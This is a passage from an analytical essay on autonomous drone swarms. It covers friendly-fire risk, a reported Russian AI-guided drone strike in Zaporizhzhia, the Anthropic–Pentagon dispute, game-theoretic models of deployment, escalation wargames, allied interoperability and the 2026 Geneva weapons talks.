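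Some accounts of the test claim more than the evidence supports. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that a swarm of ten machines killed at least two combatants. Kokhanovskyy's quoted remarks don't mention any coordination between the drones, which may have flown separately. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) qualifies its account with "if true". Kokhanovskyy makes drones, wants Ukraine to relax its ban on fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack, and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors. He therefore has an interest in showing that such weapons work, though he also took a risk by describing a test that seems to conflict with Ukraine's rules.

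If his account is accurate, the safety of Ukrainian troops depended almost entirely on the choice of area. AvBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying that everything found "in this particular area will be dead". Nothing in his remarks suggests that the software tried to tell Russian soldiers from Ukrainian ones. If it made no distinction, a detected friend was as likely to come under attack as a detected enemy. In the earlier notation, *a* equals *h*, and the share of attacks that fall on friends becomes

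$$S = \frac{f \cdot h}{f \cdot h + (1-f) \cdot h} = f$$

The share of attacks that fall on friends is then the same as the share of friends among the people and vehicles in the area. If only Russians are there, no attack falls on a Ukrainian, however crude the software. If a Ukrainian patrol makes up a tenth of those present, it receives a tenth of the attacks. Better recognition of soldiers and trucks in general would not help, because the drones would also find the patrol more reliably.

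The area also can't be changed once the link is gone. Suppose the drones can search for 30 minutes. A soldier walking at 4 kilometres an hour covers 2 kilometres in that time, so the edge of the area must be at least 2 kilometres from the nearest Ukrainian who might move towards it. If spoofing could shift the drones' navigation by 500 metres, the distance rises to 2.5 kilometres. Kokhanovskyy's quoted remarks don't include the size of the area or its distance from Ukrainian positions, so nobody outside the test can judge how safe it was.

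Friendly fire is also hard to detect when there is no video of the attack. Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes that when jamming cuts a drone off, nobody can verify what it saw or targeted, even afterwards. He is concerned with war crimes, but the same problem arises if the drone hits a Ukrainian scout. The scout's unit would probably blame the Russians, and the strike would not be recorded as friendly fire.

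### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The drone apparently chose its own target in the last part of its flight and then hit something else, which makes the case relevant here even though it was not friendly fire.

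The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises the reconstruction that Ukrainian officials and drone experts gave to the New York Times. Operators had sent the drone, a small fixed-wing Molniya, to a specific petrol station, where its software was to find the propane tanks it had been trained to recognise. The drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded close by.

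If that is right, the drone may have identified its target correctly but killed the wrong people because it could not fly a clear path to the target. Even a swarm that never mistakes a friendly vehicle for an enemy tank could kill friendly soldiers this way if they were sheltering behind a wall on the way to the tank. A protected zone around friendly troops therefore has to exclude flight paths as well as targets. A pilot with a working link might have steered around the building or broken off the attack. But pilots also fly into buildings, and a single crash cannot show that the software does so more often.

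Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists circumstantial but fairly strong evidence that no person guided the drone. The Molniya drones that Ukrainian investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin computers inside the drones and could read the memory because the Russians had not encrypted it. The memory held images of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code listing the kinds of object to attack.

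But the reconstruction has gaps. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters two other wrecks, not the drone that killed the three people. Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its computers, but this does not establish what the software did on 6 July. Ukraine also has an interest in publicising Russian attacks on civilians, while Russia has good reason to stay silent about a failed test. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies called the incident the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians. Other cases may have gone undocumented, because investigators can identify them only when enough of the computer survives.

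About six drones that transmit nothing are also unlikely to be a swarm, since they would have no obvious way to coordinate. But if they all had the same software and the same difficulty with buildings, that shared error could have made them all crash short of their targets.

The recovered computers weaken Castellanos-Jankiewicz's claim that nobody can find out what such a drone was looking for. In this case the Ukrainians could, but the Russians who launched it may have learned little because the wreckage fell on Ukrainian territory. After a friendly-fire accident, the wreckage would usually land among the forces of the side that launched the drone. An army that wanted to know the cause could equip its drones with crash-resistant memory that records what they identify. It would have to encrypt the record, because most of the drones would still come down among the enemy.

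In Russian-occupied Crimea, Ukraine is testing software that selects targets, according to remarks by the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov cited by Meduza. No deaths from the test attacks had been reported by late August 2026. Crimea is far from Ukrainian trenches, so the tests can provide little evidence about the risk to friendly troops.

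## Whether to deploy before rivals agree and allies are ready

Ukraine is testing software that selects targets while Russia occupies part of its territory, and few governments would ask it to wait for a treaty. A state that has not been invaded has more choice. It can hold back its armed swarms until rivals accept limits and allies agree on common procedures, or it can field them without either (unilateral deployment).

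An agreement with rivals would reduce what a state loses by holding back, while preparing allies would reduce the number of friendly soldiers its swarms hit. The state can do much of this preparation whatever its rivals decide.

### The case for going first

Supporters of early deployment usually start by pointing to the risk of jamming. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* calls fully autonomous weapons "necessary" for the American defence of the island because they can complete missions where communications are impossible. If the enemy cuts every link, an operator who must approve each attack cannot approve any. "Necessary" is too strong, because navies already have missiles that can find a ship without a link after launch, though some cost millions of dollars each.

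Friendly fire is also comparatively easy to avoid when defending Taiwan, because ships are large and few friendly vessels are likely to be in the middle of an invasion fleet. The argument from jamming is therefore strongest where few friendly forces are nearby, and weaker for a brigade that wants to use the same swarm beside its own infantry.

A second argument is that speed and numbers decide battles. Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, spoke of operating at "machine speed". Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, explains the attraction as the ability to act faster than an opponent can decide. Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, announced the Replicator programme in 2023 and presented thousands of cheap autonomous systems as an answer to China's greater numbers of ships, missiles and people. Human approval limits both advantages,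 because one operator can check only a few targets at a time.

Rivals may not wait to deploy. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government until 2021, acknowledged the concern that autonomous weapons could make escalation more likely. It still opposed a global ban, partly because it expected Russia and China to break one.

Early use also brings experience. Swarmer's drones overloaded their own network on early combat missions, and the US Navy's drone boats got a physical safety button after an accident. But an army can learn only from mistakes it can see, and the ten drones sent out near Bakhmut, for example, transmitted no video. An army also can't learn how often a swarm would attack friendly troops if the swarm never flies near them.

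The roboticist Ronald Arkin made a more humane argument in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He proposed that robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they feel no fear or anger and don't need to shoot first to save themselves. Arkin was mostly concerned with civilians, but the argument also applies to friendly fire. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed a missile was coming at them. A cheap drone can fly closer to an unidentified vehicle for a second look, and if the vehicle turns out to be hostile, the army loses only a drone. Horowitz also points out that tired, angry or badly trained people make fatal mistakes, and that algorithms might do better.

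This is the best of the arguments, but it conflicts with the argument from speed. A drone that spends ten more seconds looking is not attacking at machine speed, and a commander who fears losing will be tempted to turn off the extra check. Arkin's proposal was also a hypothesis about what robots might become, and none of the trials described earlier compared a swarm with trained soldiers on the same mix of friends and enemies.

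### Who pays for the mistakes

When a swarm attacks the army that launched it, it harms the soldiers nearby rather than the rival. The army may also lose the use of the weapon, as largely happened with the Patriot missile system in 2003. An army that fields a swarm too early could lose it in the middle of a campaign that depends on it.

An accident during early deployment could leave commanders unwilling to use drone swarms for years, even if later versions were safer. Horowitz describes a cycle in which people first trust a new technology too much and then, after disappointments, too little. Early deployment falls in the first period, when operators are least likely to look for errors.

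In February 2026, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, wrote that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). He said the company would not knowingly supply a product that put American troops and civilians at risk. Anthropic already supplied the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, with models for intelligence analysis and planning, but refused to let it use them in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

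Amodei called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital and thought fully autonomous ones might also prove critical to national defence, but he wanted more reliable models and proper oversight first. He said the Pentagon had not accepted an offer to work together on reliability.

Hegseth had given Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February to drop both restrictions, according to ASIS International's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails*. Amodei said officials threatened to remove Claude from their systems, label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law. He noted that the last two threats contradict each other, since one treats Claude as dangerous and the other as essential. The company said in a statement quoted in Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to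 Pentagon's demands* (2026) that revised contract language had made "virtually no progress" on the restrictions.

Earlier on the day of Amodei's statement, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that the department did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, and was asking only to use the model for all lawful purposes. Although the two sides seemed to want nearly the same thing, "all lawful purposes" includes fully autonomous weapons, because American policy permits them. The government may want such weapons in a war even if it does not want them now.

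The Pentagon's better argument is that the government should decide how a weapon is used, because voters can remove a government that misuses it but have no such hold over a supplier. Officers also cannot easily plan operations that rely on a tool whose maker may object. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, but held that a company may still decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe.

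The dispute is weak evidence about how often a swarm would hit its own side. Amodei's statement contains no test results and concerns large general models, which have improved since February. Most small drones recognise targets with much simpler programs, so his warning applies more directly to designs in which a large model commands the whole swarm, as in the simulation by Ullah and colleagues. Even the stronger model in that simulation let disguised intruders through.

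### A game between two states

A simple game shows how these arguments interact. Two rival states each decide whether to deploy armed swarms or wait. If both wait, each gets 0. A state that deploys alone gains an advantage worth 3, and its rival loses 3. If both deploy, the advantages cancel and each loses 1 from the expense and the added danger of war. Any state that deploys also loses *c* from its own friendly fire and loss of control. Each pair in the table lists the state's payoff first, then its rival's.

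| | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **State waits** | 0, 0 | −3, 3 − *c* |
| **State deploys** | 3 − *c*, −3 | −1 − *c*, −1 − *c* |

If the rival waits, deploying is better when 3 − *c* is more than 0, so when *c* is below 3. If the rival deploys, deploying is better when −1 − *c* is more than −3, so when *c* is below 2. There are therefore three cases:

- **Below 2**, each state deploys whatever the other does. With *c* at 1, both end up with −2, although both would have got 0 by waiting. This is the prisoner's dilemma.
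- **Between 2 and 3**, each wants to deploy only if the other does not.
- **Above 3**, waiting is best whatever the rival does.

The middle case is unstable because each state would like the other to be the one that waits. Suppose the rival deploys with probability *q*. The state is indifferent between its two choices when

$$(3-c)(1-q) + (-1-c)\,q = -3q \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 3-c$$

When *c* is 2.5, *q* is one half. If both states randomize this way, there is a one-in-four chance that both deploy, in which case each gets −3.5, its worst possible result.

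Making swarms safer can leave both states worse off. With *c* at 3.5, both wait and each gets 0. If engineers halve the danger, so that *c* falls to 1.75, both deploy and each gets −2.75. Even with perfectly safe swarms, where *c* is 0, each gets −1. This result assumes that both states lose when both have swarms, even perfectly safe ones. A government that expects swarms to deter wars, or to spare its soldiers from more dangerous work, would replace the −1 with a higher number. If that number were above *c*, both states would prefer deploying together to waiting together.

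States may also have different values of *c*. An army that fights among allied troops, or whose public reacts strongly to friendly fire, has a higher *c* than one that tolerates heavy losses. If *c* is 1 for one state and 2.5 for the other, the first deploys whatever the second does, and the second does best to wait, with a payoff of −3. The more careful state therefore has a strong reason to make its swarms safer, but it also has reason to fear that it will deploy them before they are safer.

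The model treats *c* as known, but nobody knows it. If *c* is equally likely to be 1 or 4, a state that deploys at once against a waiting rival gets 0.5 on average. A state that tests first and deploys only if *c* is 1 gets 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 1. Testing therefore doubles the expected payoff, provided the rival is still waiting when the tests end.

States also make the choice more than once, which makes restraint easier. Suppose they agree to wait, and that if either cheats, both deploy every year from then on. Let δ be the weight a state gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. Cheating brings 3 − *c* for one year and costs 1 + *c* in each later year, so it doesn't pay when

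$$3-c \;\le\; \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,(1+c) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \delta \ge \frac{3-c}{4}$$

With *c* at 1, a state needs to value next year only half as much as this one. That condition is modest, but it assumes that each state would discover the other's cheating within a year. A swarm that requires permission and one that doesn't can be the same aircraft with different software, which satellite photographs can't distinguish. The formula also assumes that there will be another round, but a state that loses a war may not get one.

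The game leaves out civilians, allies and partial deployment. It also represents every outcome of two swarms meeting as the same loss of 1.

### When two swarms meet

Swarms on opposite sides could respond to each other faster than anybody could stop them. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports the fear of "flash wars", in which the speed of autonomous weapons leads a state to provoke a larger conflict than it intended. Altmann and Sauer's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) concluded that such weapons are likely to spread and to make crises less stable.

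Suppose one state's swarm mistakes a patrol boat for an attacker and strikes it. The rival's swarm responds to each attack with an average of 1.5 attacks, the first swarm does the same, and each response takes five seconds. After a minute, the twelfth response consists of about 130 attacks, and the head of government may not yet have heard about the boat.

If one side answers each attack with *x* attacks and the other with *y*, the exchange grows when *xy* is above 1 and dies out when it is below 1. Suppose the first state limits its swarm to 0.6 attacks per attack received, while the rival stays at 1.5. The product is then 0.9, so the exchange ends after 25 attacks on average. One state can therefore stop the spiral without any agreement, but it suffers 15 of the 25 attacks. Real swarms would also run out of drones and targets, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

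Evidence on how governments would behave comes mostly from wargames. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Yuna Wong describes one she helped design to find out whether decisions at machine speed lead to escalation at machine speed. In its future scenario, China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all of them had autonomous systems. The fighting grew until it killed people, which raised the tension sharply, although the designers had wondered whether robots might just destroy one another without anybody caring. Wong said the machines escalated in ways people had not expected and could not manage.

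In its summary of the study, RAND attributes inadvertent escalation in the game to the speed of the autonomous systems. RAND also suggests that crewed weapons may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse at understanding human signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

Players also changed how much autonomy their weapons had in order to show resolve, which may be the most important finding for friendly fire. A government that switches its swarm to automatic to look determined is choosing the setting for its effect on the rival, even though its own troops have to operate near the swarm. The signal may also fail, because the rival might not notice a change in software.

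RAND calls the study exploratory, and its summary describes only one game. The designers and players presumably had to decide how the imaginary machines would behave, so some of the escalation may reflect what they already feared. The game is good evidence that intelligent people can lose control of such a crisis, but not of how likely that is.

GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* describes an earlier study by Horowitz that applied deterrence research and examples from military history to autonomous weapons. It focused on how the weapons' speed and the loss of human control might affect arms races and escalation. The 2026 article concentrates on nuclear-armed states and argues that leaders who fear losing a fast conventional war may adopt dangerous nuclear policies, such as launching on warning of attack or giving local commanders advance authority to fire.

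Horowitz also sets out the opposing case. Leaders dislike giving up control over escalation, armed forces want weapons that work, and faster detection of a missile could give a leader more time to think. He concludes that the risk depends mainly on whether a state trusts its ability to strike back after a nuclear attack, because a state that does has less reason to take chances with AI.

The article is theoretical, and Horowitz says there is not enough evidence to settle the question. It also deals more with nuclear forces than with swarms that hunt tanks. Armed forces do want weapons that work, but that is a weak safeguard. The US Army presumably wanted Patriot to work, yet it left a fault uncorrected after tests had revealed it.

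The experts who played a second wargame concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for uncrewed craft even if China refused or cheated. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes the game, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) ran with the Hoover Institution. It was set six years in the future, when an American carrier group supports the Philippines against China and both powers have large uncrewed forces.

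Tom Shugart, the former submarine commander who convened the game, thought the rules would barely constrain the United States, which would probably program its drones that way anyway. He also thought they would put pressure on China and make at least one side's behavior predictable. CNAS (2024) proposed building on existing safety rules for ships and aircraft, but conceded that such measures have rarely succeeded. Safe-distance rules would prevent some encounters, but they would not stop a swarm that had already mistaken a friendly boat for an enemy.

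### Allies who are not ready

Allies affect the game through *c*. If a swarm can't recognise their vehicles, the cost of deploying it goes up, and much of that increase falls on people who had no say in the decision. Lee (2026) argues in *Technological Sophistication of Drones and Required Interoperability* that AI-enabled advances in drones increase the need for allied forces to be able to operate together. Lee begins with an attempted attack on Germany's Leipzig/Halle airport in August 2026, involving a drone loaded with explosives. Defending such a place could put police drones, military interceptors and allied aircraft in the same airspace.

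Suppose allies own a fifth of the friendly vehicles in an area. The swarm's software declares 1 percent of its own army's vehicles hostile, but 15 percent of allied vehicles, because its makers had few images of them. The average false-hostile rate is

$$0.8 \times 1\% + 0.2 \times 15\% = 3.8\%$$

Allied vehicles then suffer 79 percent of the mistaken attacks. An army that tested the swarm only on its own vehicles would expect a rate of 1 percent and might consider the swarm ready.

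Sharing images, as the three armies did at Salisbury Plain, should reduce this gap. The allies also need common identification codes, agreed limits on what the swarm may attack, and a way for an allied officer to stop it. NATO's 32 members would need 496 agreements to arrange this pair by pair, but only one if they all adopted a common standard. Until they do, a coalition can at least exclude the swarm from areas where allied troops may be.

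Allies may still have political objections after the technical preparation is done. France, Germany and Italy were among 50 states that called in October for negotiations on binding rules for autonomous weapons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. Belgium co-sponsored a similar proposal. All four are NATO members, while the United States opposed binding rules. Britain did not join the 50, so its partnership with the United States on swarms is probably a poor guide to how easily other allies would join.

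Earlier disagreements over weapons suggest that allies would rarely refuse to fight alongside a country that deploys swarms. Many NATO members, for example, have joined the treaty banning cluster munitions, while the United States has not. The treaty lets its members take part in joint operations with countries that still use the weapons, as long as they don't use them or expressly request their use when the choice of munitions is theirs. Allies could similarly decline to use swarms but still join operations with countries that do.

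Even a limited refusal would have military consequences. An allied brigade might keep its troops several kilometres away from any area where a swarm is active, which could open a gap in the line. A host country might ban launches from its territory, as Gallego warned. If the swarm replaces fewer soldiers than these restrictions keep out of action, deploying it weakens the coalition.

### What Geneva decided

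Waiting for rivals to agree currently means waiting for agreement under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. After years of talks about autonomous weapons, they began meeting in Geneva on 16 November 2026 to review the treaty.

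Most states that took a position wanted to start negotiating a binding treaty. Bot Mutiny reports that the group of 50, led by Ireland, proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) names Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as the sponsors of a proposal to launch negotiations. Halfway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) quotes a Swissinfo report that puts the number at nearly 100.

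Russia and the United States resisted legal rules on AI weapons. The United States largely prefers to let each state set its own controls in line with the law of war, according to *Bot Mutiny*. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and that its chief delegate reportedly had no instructions to accept any negotiations. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for such rules, but his account of the drafting is the most detailed.

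The original proposal was for a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had bracketed its main parts as disputed, and some wanted to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". On Friday the treaty's supporters began to give way, and the "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words as well, and they were gone by 3:30.

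The members finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years, but did not settle whether it would be binding. The conference president, Julien Thöni, said the work should establish which weapons the law of war forbids and which it allows subject to rules, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The Swiss government called the result a significant step forward, while campaigners called it watered down. The campaigners' reading is more useful to a defence ministry deciding whether to wait, because Russia and the United States can each still block a binding text.

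A state that waits for agreement in the CCW will wait until 2028 at the earliest, and perhaps indefinitely. The Pentagon plans to have its Autonomous Warfare Command operating in October 2027. The states that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither of those treaties. A treaty without them would leave a state's main rivals free to deploy, and could widen the legal gap between the United States and its allies.

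Even a binding treaty might do little about friendly fire, which the law of war does not usually forbid. Rules that required a working stop command, or limited where and how long a swarm could operate, would protect friendly troops as a side effect, but a state can adopt those rules on its own.

### Between full deployment and abstention

Armed forces can field a swarm under restrictions, each of which reduces a different danger. The assessments in this table are inferred from how each restriction works, because no armed force has published a comparison.

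| Option | Danger to friendly forces | Danger of escalation | Military price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive use only | May stay high, because friends crowd the defended area | Lower, because the swarm does not attack first | Enemy forces can gather undisturbed |
| Only areas without friendly troops | Much lower while the map is current | Possibly higher if the targets are deep in a rival's territory | No help in close combat |
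| Time limits | Lower, because a fault has less time to repeat itself | Lower | An enemy can hide until the limit expires |
| Shared identification standards | Lower, especially for allies | Little change | Slow to agree; one captured device may endanger every ally |
| Incident reporting | Lower on later missions | Lower if rivals take part | Reports reveal weaknesses |

Restricting a swarm to defence is mainly a way to prevent escalation, and friendly fire remains a risk. Patriot, a defensive weapon, shot down friendly aircraft, and *Gettysburg* was defending itself when it fired at two friendly jets. Suppose 200 friendly drones and 10 enemy drones approach a base in a day. With a false-hostile rate of 2 percent and a 90 percent chance of recognising an enemy, a defensive swarm would attack four friends and nine enemies. About 31 percent of its attacks would fall on friends, compared with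 about 0.1 percent for the same software deep in enemy territory.

Restricting the swarm to areas without friendly troops protects soldiers well, but it pushes the swarm towards targets far behind the front. Horowitz warns that drones could help find mobile nuclear missile launchers, and that a state which fears losing them may feel pressure to strike first. A government that uses swarms at long range should therefore keep them out of areas where a nuclear-armed rival has such launchers, even if no friendly soldier is within 100 kilometres.

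Area and time limits work well together, since a short mission gives troops less time to walk into the area. In the game, suppose both limits together cut a state's *c* from 2.5 to 0.5 but halve its advantage over a waiting rival, from 3 to 1.5. If the rival waits, the state gets 1 from limited deployment, 0.5 from full deployment and 0 from waiting. If the rival deploys fully, suppose the limits raise the state's loss, not counting *c*, from 1 to 2. The state then gets −2.5 from limited deployment, −3.5 from full deployment and −3 from waiting.

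With these invented numbers, limited deployment is the best choice whatever the rival does. Against a waiting rival, it beats full deployment as long as the limits preserve more than a third of the advantage. But it does not end the rivalry, because the rival sees armed swarms and has only the state's word that they are limited. Commanders may also drop the limits when a battle goes badly, so it would help to build some of them into software that field units cannot change.

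Shared identification standards take longer, but they need only the allies' consent. An army could start with the units most likely to encounter its swarms and add others as they install the equipment. The standard also has to state what a swarm does when a friendly unit doesn't answer an identification signal. Otherwise, a soldier with a broken transponder might be safe near one ally's drones but at risk of attack from another's.

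Incident reporting can include rivals. Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed to prevent dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. It would give countries a forum for sharing information about deploying military systems that use machine learning. If a swarm struck a rival's boat by mistake, the swarm's owner could use the forum to report the error before the rival chose a response. The rival might not believe the report, and a report that took ten minutes would arrive too late if the exchange of attacks lasted only one minute. The agreement would therefore work best alongside a limit on how many attacks a swarm may make before a person has to authorise more.
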